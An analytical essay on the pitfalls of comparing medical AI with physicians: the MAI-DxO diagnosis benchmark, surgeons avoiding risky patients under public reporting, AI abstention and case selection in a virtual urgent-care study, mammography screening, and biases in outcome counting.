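On 22 October 2026 *Science* published a later version of the study, in which physicians could use references. They scored 36% and the AI 83%, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). The Korean news article *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that these physicians had textbooks and internet search, and that generalists without references scored 22%, close to the preprint's 19.9%. It also reports that the AI scored 80% and physicians 47% on a separate set of emergency admissions in the United States.

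| Physicians | Cases | Physicians' score | AI's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 21 generalists, no references (2025) | Journal cases | 19.9% | 79.9% to 85.5% | 60 to 66 |
| Best of those 21 (2025) | Journal cases | 41% | 79.9% to 85.5% | 39 to 45 |
| Generalists, no references (2026) | Journal cases | 22% | 83% | 61 |
| Generalists with textbooks and internet (2026) | Journal cases | 36% | 83% | 47 |
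| Physicians (2026) | Emergency admissions | 47% | 80% | 33 |

Access to references narrowed the gap from 61 points to 47. The critics were right that the ban had held the physicians back, but it accounted for a little less than a quarter of the gap. The ratio of the AI's accuracy to the physicians' fell by a larger share, from about 3.8 to 2.3.

The choice of comparator can therefore make a headline more impressive. According to 박, Microsoft said that the tool was up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors in diagnosing rare diseases and emergencies. The 3.7 figure is for the journal cases, with physicians who worked without references. For the emergency admissions, the ratio was 1.7. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) used the fairer comparison, "more than twice as accurate as general physicians", which also specifies the kind of physician.

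The 14-point gain could be slightly too high or too low. If any physicians found the published case while searching, 36% is too high. If they had little practice at searching quickly for rare diseases, or little patience for it in a part of the study they weren't paid for, a more practiced or patient group would have gained more.

The AI system changed too. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch, reports that MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the simulated panel added some. The preprint showed a similar pattern, with o3 scoring 78.6% alone and 81.9% with a single panel. Despite the newer models, the AI's best published score fell slightly, from 85.5% to 83%. The 85.5% came from several panels working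 in parallel, so the two figures probably describe different configurations.

Newer models also weaken one of the preprint's safeguards against memorisation. Most of the 56 hidden cases appeared after the 2025 models' training data ended, so those models could not have memorised them, but GPT-5.5 probably could have. The emergency admissions are some reassurance that memorisation doesn't explain the AI's scores, because hospitals don't publish routine records as solved puzzles, and the AI scored nearly as well on the admissions as on the journal cases. The gap between the AI and the physicians was smaller on the admissions because the physicians did much better on them than on the journal cases.

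### Doctors in a study and doctors at work

Even the right experts, with the right references, may perform differently in a study than at work, a difference radiologists call the laboratory effect. In *The "Laboratory" Effect* (2008), David Gur and colleagues had nine radiologists read mammograms under study conditions, including some they had originally read in their own clinics. On average, the radiologists had done better in the clinic. They also differed less from one another there, so the study exaggerated how much radiologists vary.

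The effect can also go the other way. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a clinic's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers there, but only about 12% when they read the same images in a laboratory, where half showed cancer. Radiologists who expect to find cancer look harder for it, or are more willing to call a doubtful shadow a cancer. An AI that misses 15% of cancers would look worse than radiologists in a laboratory study like this, but in the clinic it could catch many cancers that they miss.

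The laboratory effect can favour either side, depending on what the study changed about normal practice. Microsoft's physicians knew that a wrong answer would harm nobody, and the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, or about seven hours in total, working through a chat window. They asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests per case, although they could have ordered any number. Physicians who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, so some may have stopped too early. A doctor at work who has no diagnosis after 12 minutes can order another scan or see the patient on another day.

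However, low effort by the physicians cannot explain most of the gap. The tests and visits they ordered would have cost an average of $2,963 per case, while MAI-DxO in its low-cost configuration diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly and spent $2,397. The AI's advantage therefore came mostly from which tests it chose and how it interpreted the results.

The emergency experiment by Brodeur and colleagues gave its two physicians written records and no contact with the patients. Michigan Public reports that clinicians at work also have to take in images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A doctor at the bedside can see that someone is grey and sweating before anyone writes it down. The AI was also limited to the records, but it would only read text in practice, whereas the physicians lost part of their usual method. David Reich of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, who had no part in the study, still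 called the system "possibly ready for prime time" and thought the open question was how to use it in a way that improves care.

Reports of that experiment also show how one person's score can be presented as a whole profession's. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives 55% as the score for physicians, but that was the better of the two physicians' scores. Using their average would have widened the AI's lead from about 12 points to 14.5, so the simplification favoured the humans.

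An alternative is to compare the AI with clinicians doing their own jobs. With real patients, Google's AMIE roughly matched clinicians on diagnosis, and the AI in the study of virtual urgent care visits made better treatment recommendations than the clinicians did. Both groups of clinicians could see the AI's output, so neither study shows how well clinicians do without AI. That may matter less every year, as it becomes normal for physicians to have access to a language model.

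### One doctor, the right specialist or the whole hospital

Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare AI models with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists", and leave the question open. Medicine is too large for one person to master, so health systems divide it between generalists and specialists who work together. Nori and colleagues argue that AI models combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth, and that nobody should expect a single doctor to solve every kind of journal case.

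The question is more pressing because MAI-DxO simulates a team. One simulated colleague argues against the leading diagnosis and another checks the work, while each human worked alone. If four physicians each solved 36% of the cases and their errors were independent, at least one would name the right diagnosis in 83% of cases, the same as the AI's score. A real team of four generalists would do worse, because doctors tend to miss the same cases and the team would also have to recognise which member was right. The AI has the same problem with its simulated colleagues. Running several panels in parallel raised its accuracy only from 81.9% to 85.5%, presumably because copies of one model make similar mistakes.

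A team with the right specialists would probably do much better than four generalists, but no version of the study tested one. A fair comparison with specialists is harder to design than critics tend to allow. Comparing the AI with the hospitals that treated the patients would be unfair, because the journal publishes cases that somebody eventually solved, which puts the hospitals' success rate close to 100%. The journal also invites an expert to reason through each case aloud, but the expert often comes from the relevant field, and choosing a blood specialist for a patient with a blood disease gives away part of the diagnosis. In a real hospital, somebody who does not know the diagnosis has to decide where to send the patient.

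A fair test would therefore include the referral. A generalist would see each case first and send it to whichever specialist seemed appropriate, and that specialist could pass it on again. The study would score the final answer and record the time and money the process took. In the invented hospital with ten specialties, the AI's 75% beats the hospital only if fewer than 70% of cases reach the right specialist. The AI's advantage there comes mainly from not needing referrals, and it would be larger in a health system that refers people badly.

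Microsoft answers calls to compare its AI with specialists by saying that many people can't see one. Сизов reports that Dominic King, a vice-president at Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in providing care is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply. Nori and colleagues similarly expect the gains to matter most to clinicians in remote or poorly equipped places. If a patient's alternative is a generalist with a search engine, the AI should be compared with the generalist, and the figures to use are 36% against 83%. If the alternative is nobody, even a mediocre AI could be an improvement, as long as its mistakes do little harm.

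This is a good argument about the choice of doctor, but it fits the rest of the test poorly. The Gatekeeper immediately returns the result of any scan, biopsy or laboratory test that the player orders, while places without specialists tend to lack scanners and pathologists too. Nori and colleagues list test availability among the factors a practical system would have to consider. They also built a version of MAI-DxO that can question the patient but not order tests, and its results would be more relevant to a village clinic than the 83% figure.

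The argument does not support a claim that the AI is better than doctors in general, or that it is close to "medical superintelligence", as Microsoft AI's chief executive Mustafa Suleyman has described it. Supporting either claim would require the AI to beat the people who normally solve these cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also didn't establish any effect on patients. Microsoft plans to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which has specialists on site.

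The test also grades generalists on something that isn't quite their job. Nori and colleagues describe a primary care physician's role in a difficult cancer case as forming a first hypothesis and referring the patient to a cancer specialist. On the Judge's scale, a physician who recognises the general type of disease but gets the specific cause wrong scores 3 out of 5, which counts as a failure. A physician who suspected a lymphoma, named the wrong kind and would have referred the patient to a haematologist might therefore fail the case, just like one who had no idea.

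## Refusing, withholding and handing over difficult cases

A generalist who refers a difficult patient to a specialist is usually practising good medicine, but the referral also moves a likely failure from the generalist's record to the specialist's. Ernest Codman, the surgeon who campaigned for hospitals to publish their results, worried in 1913 that surgeons would protect their records in this way and "fail to do desperate operations which we should do" (quoted in Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017, *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*). An AI system can also avoid difficult cases by giving no answer, but the data on surgeons are better.

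### What a surgeon gains by refusing

If a risk model estimated every patient's risk correctly, refusing very sick patients would not improve a surgeon's adjusted results on average, because each patient adds as much to expected deaths as to actual ones. But surgeons often have information about patients that the model does not include.

Suppose a surgeon has 200 patients. The model correctly estimates a 2% risk of death for 180 of them. It estimates 10% for the other 20, but the surgeon can see that their true risk is 20%. The model's predictions add up to 5.6 deaths, but about 7.6 will occur, an observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) of 1.36. If the surgeon refuses to operate on those 20, the ratio falls to 1.00. If they have a 40% chance of dying without the operation, about four more of them will die, and no surgeon's figures will include any of the deaths in this group.

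Dranove and colleagues explain that weaker surgeons have a further motive to avoid the sickest patients. Skill probably matters most with these patients, so a weak surgeon who operates only on healthier ones is hard to tell from a good one. Luck also matters more with very sick patients, and a few unexpected deaths can hurt a reputation more than a few unexpected survivals help it.

### Doctors' own accounts

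After Pennsylvania began publishing the results of bypass surgery, Schneider and Epstein surveyed the state's heart surgeons and cardiologists. 63% of surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to the surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon who would operate on such patients.

In a New York survey by Burack and colleagues, which Shahian and colleagues review, 67% of heart surgeons said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year because of the state's report cards on bypass outcomes. They were also more likely to refuse these patients than equally high-risk patients with a torn aorta, whose outcomes the state did not publish.

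Doctors who dislike report cards have a reason to exaggerate the harm, and most doctors surveyed in Pennsylvania thought the risk adjustment was inadequate. But doctors are more credible when they admit to something themselves than when they complain about colleagues. The effect could be small even if the two-thirds figure is accurate. A surgeon who does 150 operations a year and refuses one patient has turned away less than 1% of patients, and another surgeon may have operated on that patient.

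### Patients who left New York

In 1996 Omoigui and colleagues looked for refused patients in another state. The Cleveland Clinic in Ohio received about 61 bypass patients a year from New York between 1980 and 1988, and about 96 a year between 1989 and 1993. The later group was sicker than patients from anywhere else.

Shahian and colleagues set out the objections. The study period began almost two years too early, because New York did not publish its first report until December 1990. The 482 New Yorkers who went to Cleveland were also only 0.65% of the 74,359 whom the critics counted. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, found that the share of older patients leaving the state for surgery fell from at least 12.5% before the reports to 11.3% in 1992.

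Too few additional patients went from New York to Cleveland to explain why New York's death rate fell. Cleveland received about 35 more New Yorkers a year than before, while surgeons in New York did nearly 15,000 bypass operations a year. Even if those 35 had had surgery in New York and a fifth of them had died, the state's death rate would have been only about 0.05 percentage points higher. The rate fell by 0.74 points between 1989 and 1992.

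Critics of Omoigui and colleagues also point out that the number of New York bypass patients with a predicted risk above 7.5% rose by 73% between 1990 and 1992. Hospitals were recording more risk factors in those years, however, which weakens this evidence. Age is harder to exaggerate, and among New York's older bypass patients, the share over 80 rose from 7% in 1987 to 11% in 1992. That rise would be unlikely if surgeons were avoiding high-risk patients.

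### Counting the patients who had no operation

Most of these studies cover only patients who had surgery, so they omit patients whom every surgeon refused. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by also following all older Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack, because hospitals have little influence over who has one. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states from 1987 to 1994.

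After the reports began, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. Only the healthier heart attack patients became more likely to have bypass surgery. Among patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, readmissions with heart failure rose by a little over two percentage points from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had harmed patients, at least in the short run.

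The sicker patients were about as likely to have bypass surgery as before, so surgeons' refusals can't easily explain why these patients did worse. But they had fewer angioplasties, in which a cardiologist opens a blocked artery with a catheter, and all patients waited longer for treatment. Shahian and colleagues also report criticism of the study for measuring illness by hospital spending and days in hospital over the previous year. Only two states had published such reports, so anything else that changed only in those states could distort the result.

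Dranove and colleagues also found a benefit. Patients at teaching hospitals were about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals were much healthier than before, so the sickest patients were probably going to better hospitals. In California, hospitals with unusually high death rates later operated on patients whose predicted risk was about a quarter lower. This shift is good for the patients but makes the hospitals harder to compare, because their case mixes grow further apart.

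### Heart procedures in states that publish

The evidence for avoidance is stronger for angioplasty, which cardiologists often perform in emergencies. In 2010, 37.7% of older heart attack patients had the procedure in three states that published results, compared with 42.7% in seven nearby states that did not, according to NEJM Clinician. Overall death rates were similar.

In a study that Shahian and colleagues review, Waldo and colleagues compared Massachusetts and New York with six states that did not publish. In the two states that published, the odds of dying in hospital were 29% lower among patients who had the procedure, but 30% higher among those who did not and 21% higher among all heart attack patients. An analyst who saw only the procedure records would have concluded that New York and Massachusetts were doing much better.

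States differ in other ways, so these comparisons alone don't show that publication was the cause. A change in New York's rules provides stronger evidence. In 2006 the state stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. OR Manager's *Excluding high-risk cardiac patients from public reporting improves outcomes* (2016) reports that doctors then became 28% more likely to perform the procedure on these patients, and that their mortality fell by 24%. *The double edged sword of public mortality reporting* reports that New York still lagged behind other states afterwards. That gap may reflect lasting caution or different habits.

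Recent studies have found that some patients go without the procedure, but the reasons are less clear. Penn LDI's *When Hospitals Get Busier, Black Patients Face Higher Death Risk* describes research on nearly 179,000 patients at 582 American hospitals between 2019 and 2023. All had a serious type of heart attack and a confirmed blockage, but 3.5% did not have the blockage opened. The researchers suspect that doctors were protecting their performance figures, but some patients will have declined, and others may have been too ill to benefit.

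Adi, Ramsis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, read the notes of shock patients at 11 hospitals to find out why doctors had held back. The most common reasons were uncertainty about brain damage (35%), the wishes of the patient or family (29%) and other illnesses (25%). Adi and colleagues still think risk aversion plays a part. The recorded reasons are not evidence for this, but they don't rule it out, since doctors are unlikely to write in a patient's notes that the case might worsen the hospital's results.

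### Bowel cancer surgery in England

The best evidence against surgeons avoiding difficult cases comes from England, which began publishing the results of named bowel cancer surgeons in June 2013. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) covers all 111,431 patients in the national audit diagnosed between April 2011 and March 2015, whether or not they had surgery.

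Surgeons removed the tumour in a major operation in 63.3% of patients before publication of their results and 63.2% after. The average predicted risk of death among patients who had planned operations stayed at 2.7%. Surgeons could also have protected their figures by reclassifying planned operations as urgent, because the published results excluded urgent operations, but the share of urgent operations barely changed (15.5% before and 15.6% after). Deaths within 90 days of a planned operation fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, faster than the earlier trend, and patients who had no major operation did not die more often than before.

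The share of planned operations on patients whose cancer had spread fell from 9.6% to 7.2%. Vallance and colleagues attribute this to a change in practice that also occurred in other countries. The audit also changed how it recorded the spread of cancer in 2013, and its data became less complete.

The study is good evidence that naming surgeons did not cause widespread avoidance of risky patients. But the audit had been publishing each hospital's results since 2010, so any caution this caused was already there when the study began. Surgeons in England also had fewer chances to influence the data, because they could not edit the audit's records themselves. In an earlier survey, almost all of 293 English bowel surgeons worried that colleagues would avoid risky patients, which suggests that surveys overstate the problem.

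### When an AI gives no answer

An AI system abstains when it gives no answer on a case, usually because its confidence is low. Coverage is the share of all cases on which it does give an answer. Accuracy over all cases depends on both:

accuracy over all cases = (coverage × accuracy on answered cases) + ((1 − coverage) × accuracy on withheld cases)

Comparing an AI with experts on only the cases it answered can favour the AI, even though both are scored on the same cases. Suppose an AI and a doctor are each right on 700 of 1,000 cases, and the AI's confidence is unrelated to which cases the doctor gets right. The AI withholds its answers on the 200 cases where it is least confident, of which it would have got only 60 right. On the other 800, the AI is right on 640, or 80%, while the doctor is still right on 70%. The AI leads by ten points although the two are equally accurate on the full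 set.

In practice, many of the withheld cases would be hard for the doctor too, so the AI's lead would be smaller. The test could also let the doctor skip the 200 cases they are least sure about. If the doctor's confidence predicts errors as well as the AI's does, their scores will be equal again.

### From 1,023 visits to 461

The study of 461 virtual urgent care visits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite examined an AI system that abstained. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) used records from a virtual clinic that the Los Angeles hospital group Cedars-Sinai runs with the company K Health. A patient answers about 25 questions in an app in five minutes. K Health's software combines the answers with the patient's medical record and suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician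 then sees the patient by video and makes the decisions.

| | Visits removed | Visits left |
|---|---|---|
| All visits for acute symptoms, 12 June to 14 July 2024 | | 1,023 |
| Symptoms outside five chosen groups | 290 | 733 |
| Incomplete records | 94 | 639 |
| AI withheld its recommendations | 133 | 506 |
| Someone other than a physician handled the visit | 45 | 461 |

The 461 visits are 45% of those the clinic handled. Zeltzer and colleagues decided in advance to study respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental symptoms, because an earlier analysis had found the AI accurate on them. This kept them from choosing the groups after seeing the results, but the selection still favoured the AI, and the findings provide little evidence about the other 290 visits.

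They attribute the incomplete records mostly to technical faults. In 55 of the 94, the patient's answers to the AI's questions were missing or partial. Leaving these visits out is reasonable in a study of how good the AI's advice is, but a clinic that depended on the AI would have had little or no advice for those patients.

When the AI gave a patient a middling probability of needing an emergency department, it withheld its recommendations and suggested only that the physician consider sending the patient there. Zeltzer and colleagues explain that this leaves the physician to judge independently in cases where the AI's predictions may be less useful. This seems a wise way to run a clinic. But these were the visits in which it was hardest to tell how urgent the problem was, arguably the most important judgement in urgent care. Physicians handled all of them, and nobody graded how well they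 did.

Arman Shahriar, a physician writing in Sensible Medicine, objects that the AI's confidence was too low for it to give advice in 21% of the visits with complete records, even though the complaints were simple. A reader commented that with the same freedom to exclude cases, "my clinical decision making would look stellar".

### How the raters graded the advice

Four physicians with at least ten years' experience graded the AI's recommendations and the treating physician's decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. Two graders assessed each visit separately, and a third joined if their grades were more than one step apart. The sample included all 199 visits on which the AI and the treating physician differed, and a random 85 of the 262 on which they agreed. Zeltzer and colleagues then weighted the results to represent all 461 visits.

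The raters judged 77.1% of the AI's recommendations optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians' decisions. They judged 2.8% of the AI's and 4.6% of the physicians' potentially harmful. If "reasonable" also counts as a success, the AI's lead shrinks from ten points to seven (86% versus 79%). The scale probably suited the AI, because an "optimal" rating required care that followed guidelines and K Health had built rules from guidelines into its software.

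Urinary cases were about a fifth of the total but accounted for about two-thirds of the AI's net advantage. The raters preferred the AI in 40.8% of these visits and the physician in 9.2%, often because the physician had not ordered a urine test. For respiratory symptoms, they preferred the AI in 15.9% of visits and the physician in 11.7%, and for vaginal symptoms the two were level. The AI would therefore have had a smaller lead in a clinic that saw fewer urinary infections.

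The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI. Zeltzer and colleagues say this was because the AI's and the physicians' recommendations came in different formats, and they acknowledge that it may have introduced bias. A fairly small bias could explain the AI's lead. The raters preferred the AI in about 96 visits and the physician in about 52, so the lead would disappear if bias had changed their preference from the physician to the AI in about 22 visits, or 11% of those where the AI and the physician differed.

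The raters also often disagreed, and needed a third rater for 114 of the 199 visits on which the AI and the physician had differed. Their final scores agreed well, but by then they had discussed the hardest visits. Shahriar complains that readers can't tell whether these discussions helped the AI or the physicians.

K Health paid for the study, and eight of its employees are co-authors who extracted and analysed data and helped with the grading. Zeltzer and colleagues state that researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study, supervised the statistics and interpreted the results independently, and that the company checked the manuscript only for confidential information. That separation helps, but Cedars-Sinai is K Health's partner in the clinic, so only the Tel Aviv researcher worked for an institution without a stake in the clinic.

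### Physicians who could see the AI's advice

The treating physicians had to scroll down to read the AI's recommendations, and nobody knows how many did. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the senior authors, calls this the study's "major uncertainty" in Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025). Zeltzer and colleagues argue that their result is therefore a conservative estimate of how much AI could improve care, since a better display would get more physicians to use the advice.

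If the advice helped physicians, they would have scored below 67.1% without it, and the AI's lead over unaided physicians would be larger than ten points. If few physicians read it, the study is close to a comparison with unaided physicians. The ten-point figure could overstate the AI's lead over unaided physicians only if the advice misled those who read it.

The physicians could also see the patient on video and ask more questions, and the raters credited them with adapting when a patient's story changed. But they had to agree on a plan with a real person, who might refuse a test or press for antibiotics, while nobody had to accept the AI's plan. The study has no follow-up data, so it cannot show whether patients would have recovered faster or more often on the AI's advice.

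### Counting the withheld cases

An invented example with similar figures shows how much the withheld cases could matter. An AI answers 800 of 1,000 cases and is right on 77% of them. Doctors are right on 67% of the same 800 and on 60% of the 200 the AI withholds, or 65.6% overall.

| How the 200 withheld cases count | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Left out for both sides | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| The AI answers them and is right on 40% | 69.6% | 65.6% |
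| The AI answers them and is right on 20% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| As failures for the AI | 61.6% | 65.6% |
| Doctors take them over from the AI | 73.6% | 65.6% |

The AI has 80 more successes than the doctors on the 800 cases it answers, but the two tie overall if it would get 40 of the 200 withheld cases (20%) right and the doctors get 120. Counting abstentions as failures makes sense if nobody is available to help, as on a public website. The last row suits a service in which doctors are available, where abstention is a strength. That service does 8 points better than doctors alone, but this is the combined result of the AI and the doctors.

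In the K Health study, the AI covered 506 of the 639 visits with complete records, or 79%. To lose its ten-point lead overall, it would have had to do about 38 points worse than the physicians on the withheld visits. That is a large deficit, particularly because the AI withheld them over doubt about urgency, not diagnosis. But if bias in the grading had doubled the true lead from five points to ten, a deficit of 19 points would be enough.

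### Experts who are left with the hard cases

An AI that takes the easy cases also lowers the experts' overall success rate. Suppose a service's experts succeed on 95% of 800 easy cases and 60% of 200 hard ones. The service then gives 700 of the easy cases to an AI that succeeds on 93% of them.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, before the AI | 800 | 200 | 880 | 88.0% |
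| Experts, after | 100 | 200 | 215 | 71.7% |
| AI, after | 700 | 0 | 651 | 93.0% |
| Whole service, after | 800 | 200 | 866 | 86.6% |

The experts are as good as before, but their success rate has fallen by 16 points and is now 21 points below the AI's. The service as a whole has become slightly worse, because the AI is 2 points weaker than the experts on the cases it took, yet a manager who saw only the two success rates might well give the AI more work. Comparing the AI with the experts' old rate of 88% would also mislead, since that rate included the hard cases.

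Breast screening is a likely place for this to happen. *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* reviews studies in which AI correctly identified between 17% and 91% of normal mammograms, which would leave radiologists with the more complex or ambiguous ones. Suppose radiologists read 1,000 mammograms, call back 40 women for further tests and find five cancers. An AI then removes 500 normal scans, none of which the radiologists would have called back. They still call back 40 women and find five cancers, but from only 500 scans, so their recall rate doubles from 4% to 8% and their detection rate doubles from 5 to 10 cancers per 1,000 scans read. They seem more prone to false alarms and better at finding cancer, though their decisions haven't changed.

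Their real performance could improve as well, because radiologists tend to miss fewer cancers when more of the scans they read show one.

### Radiologists who choose when to use AI

Sometimes doctors decide which cases involve the AI. In PRAIM, a study within Germany's breast screening programme, radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use software with AI support. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the programme, and a woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her two had used the software.

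*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports results from the PRAIM study, which covered 12 sites and 119 radiologists. When its confidence was high, the AI marked a scan as normal or warned that it was suspicious. It made no prediction on the other scans. Unlike the K Health study, PRAIM kept these scans in the results, so abstention could not improve the AI group's figures.

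According to *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, 463,094 women were screened between July 2021 and February 2023, 260,739 of them with AI support. Radiologists found cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group, 17.6% more than in the control group, or about one more per 1,000. They also called back a slightly smaller share of women in the AI group.

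Because the radiologists chose when to use AI, the scans read with AI and those read without it may have had different case mixes. The researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read each scan and for the AI's own prediction, using a method called overlap weighting. The method first estimates how likely radiologists were to use AI on each kind of scan. It then weights each scan by the probability that it would have been in the other group, so the result depends most on the kinds of scan that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

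Suppose radiologists use AI on 80% of 10,000 clearly normal scans and on 40% of 10,000 others. They find cancer in 1 per 1,000 of the clearly normal scans and 10 per 1,000 of the others, with or without AI. The raw detection rate is 4.0 per 1,000 with AI and 7.75 without, which makes the AI look harmful. Under overlap weighting, each clearly normal scan counts as 0.2 of a scan if read with AI and 0.8 if read without it. Each of the other scans counts as 0.6 with AI and 0.4 without. The AI and non-AI groups then each contain the equivalent of 1,600 clearly normal scans and 2,400 others, and both have a detection rate of 6.4 per 1,000.

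Weighting would not help if radiologists used the AI when something unrecorded about a scan troubled them, because the AI group would then contain more cancers. This could explain the whole difference only if that group had about 18% more detectable cancers than the control group among scans with the same AI prediction and the same radiologists. The recall rates are some evidence against this kind of selection, since radiologists would normally call back more women from a group with more troubling scans, but they called back slightly fewer from the AI group. Randomised screening trials avoid the problem because radiologists do not choose which scans are read with AI.

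## Outcomes that are known for only some cases

To score a decision as right or wrong, researchers need to know the truth about the case, but the decision itself often determines whether they can find out. A radiologist who sees nothing suspicious does not order a biopsy, and a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. Surgeons' results have a milder form of this problem, because a hospital's count of deaths can miss patients who die after discharge.

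### Deaths that fall outside the count

Researchers usually count deaths in hospital or within 30 days of the operation, according to *Estimation of the postoperative fatality window in colorectal cancer surgery*, and some have recently extended the window to 90 days. In-hospital deaths are the easiest to count, but the total depends on how early a hospital sends its patients home.

In *Comparing hospital mortality*, Kristoffersen, Helgeland and colleagues (2012) linked Norwegian hospital records with the national death register to measure the effect of leaving out deaths outside hospital. They studied about 136,000 patients admitted between 1997 and 2001 with a first heart attack, a stroke or a hip fracture. Among patients who died within 30 days of admission, 11.1% of those with heart attacks, 16.5% of those with strokes and 51.0% of those with hip fractures died outside hospital. The death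 rate after hip fracture was 7.6% counting all deaths and 3.6% counting only deaths in hospital.

Missing half the deaths would do little harm to a comparison if every hospital missed the same share, but average stays after a hip fracture ranged from 5.6 to 30.4 days, and hospitals with shorter stays would tend to miss more. Leaving out deaths that happened elsewhere moved 42% of the 58 hospitals by more than ten places in the adjusted hip-fracture ranking. It also changed which hospitals were classed as unusually good or bad, with 27.6% changing category for hip fracture, 25.4% for stroke and 18.2% for heart attack. The threshold was low enough that about 10% of hospitals would cross it by chance alone, so some of these changes probably reflect only small differences in results.

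Hospitals with longer average stays tended to have lower death rates after hip fracture when the researchers counted all deaths, including those after discharge (a correlation of −0.54). When they counted only deaths in hospital, there was almost no correlation (−0.02), probably because this count missed more deaths at hospitals with short stays. The first correlation doesn't show that longer stays saved lives, since early deaths also shorten the average stay.

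Transfers cause a similar problem. Suppose a patient spends 10 days in one hospital, moves to another and dies there 21 days later. The in-hospital count restarts at the transfer, so it records a survivor for the first hospital and a death for the second. Counted from the first admission, the death falls on day 31, so the patient is a 30-day survivor for both. Kristoffersen and colleagues recommend splitting each outcome between the hospitals according to the days spent in each. Leaving out transferred patients, who were only 6.6% of those with hip fractures, changed the category of 36.2% of hospitals. One hospital's stroke mortality went from unusually low to unusually high.

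A virtual clinic that uses AI has the same problem if it counts only the outcomes in its own records. Patients who get worse are likely to go to an emergency department, and the clinic may never find out.

A fixed 30-day window removes the effect of early discharge if somebody traces the patients after they leave, but it misses later deaths. For cancer operations in a Japanese national database, *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* found that the 30-day count included between 38.7% and 53.3% of the deaths related to surgery, depending on the operation, and that including 90% took 120 to 150 days. At one Japanese university hospital, *In-hospital mortality after surgery* found that 54 of 76 in-hospital deaths after planned operations came later than day 28, compared with 35 of 94 after emergency ones. Good intensive care can therefore delay a death past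 day 30 without saving the patient. A longer window includes more of these deaths, but also more deaths from other causes, such as cancer that has returned.

### Did hospitals wait for day 31?

A cutoff also gives surgical teams a reason to keep a dying patient on life support for a few more days. Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day …*, looked for signs of this in 1,725,291 surgical admissions to 158 American hospitals in 2010 and 2011. If teams were delaying deaths past the cutoff, deaths should jump just after day 30. They compared deaths on days 26 to 30 with deaths on days 31 to 35 at each hospital and found no significant increase at any of them.

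This result is less reassuring than it sounds. Because they tested 158 hospitals, Qiu and colleagues required a p-value of 0.00029 or less for a significant increase. Their description suggests that they compared five daily death rates with five others at each hospital. If so, the smallest p-value the test could produce was 2/252, or about 0.008, and no hospital could have met the threshold however many of its patients died on day 31. The data also left out deaths after discharge, such as those of patients who moved to a hospice on day 31.

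The survival curve for all the hospitals combined is better evidence. It shows no visible drop around day 30, though a handful of hospitals could have delayed deaths without visibly changing a curve for 1.7 million admissions. Qiu and colleagues also cite a 2017 study of bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York, where published results gave surgeons a strong motive to delay deaths. That study found no rise in deaths just after day 30. Widespread delays therefore look unlikely. Hospitals have easier ways to improve their figures, such as recording more patients as receiving palliative care. The share of deaths recorded that way rose sharply in the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2013.

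### Cancers that nobody looked for

Verification bias arises when a test's result, or the decision under study, determines who gets the procedure that would show the true outcome. In cancer screening that procedure is usually a biopsy, and doctors don't biopsy women whose mammograms look normal.

Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have cancer. A radiologist recalls 70 of them for further tests. An AI reads the same scans without affecting anyone's care and flags 80 of the women, including 60 of the radiologist's 70. The AI alone flags 20 of the cancers, the radiologist alone catches 10, and both miss 10.

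| How the cancers come to light | Known cancers | Radiologist finds | AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's true state is known | 100 | 70% | 80% |
| Biopsies only for women the radiologist recalls | 70 | 100% | 86% |
| Biopsies only for women the AI flags | 80 | 75% | 100% |
| Biopsies for women whom either flags | 90 | 78% | 89% |
| Radiologist's recalls, plus follow-up that finds half the rest | 85 | 82% | 82% |
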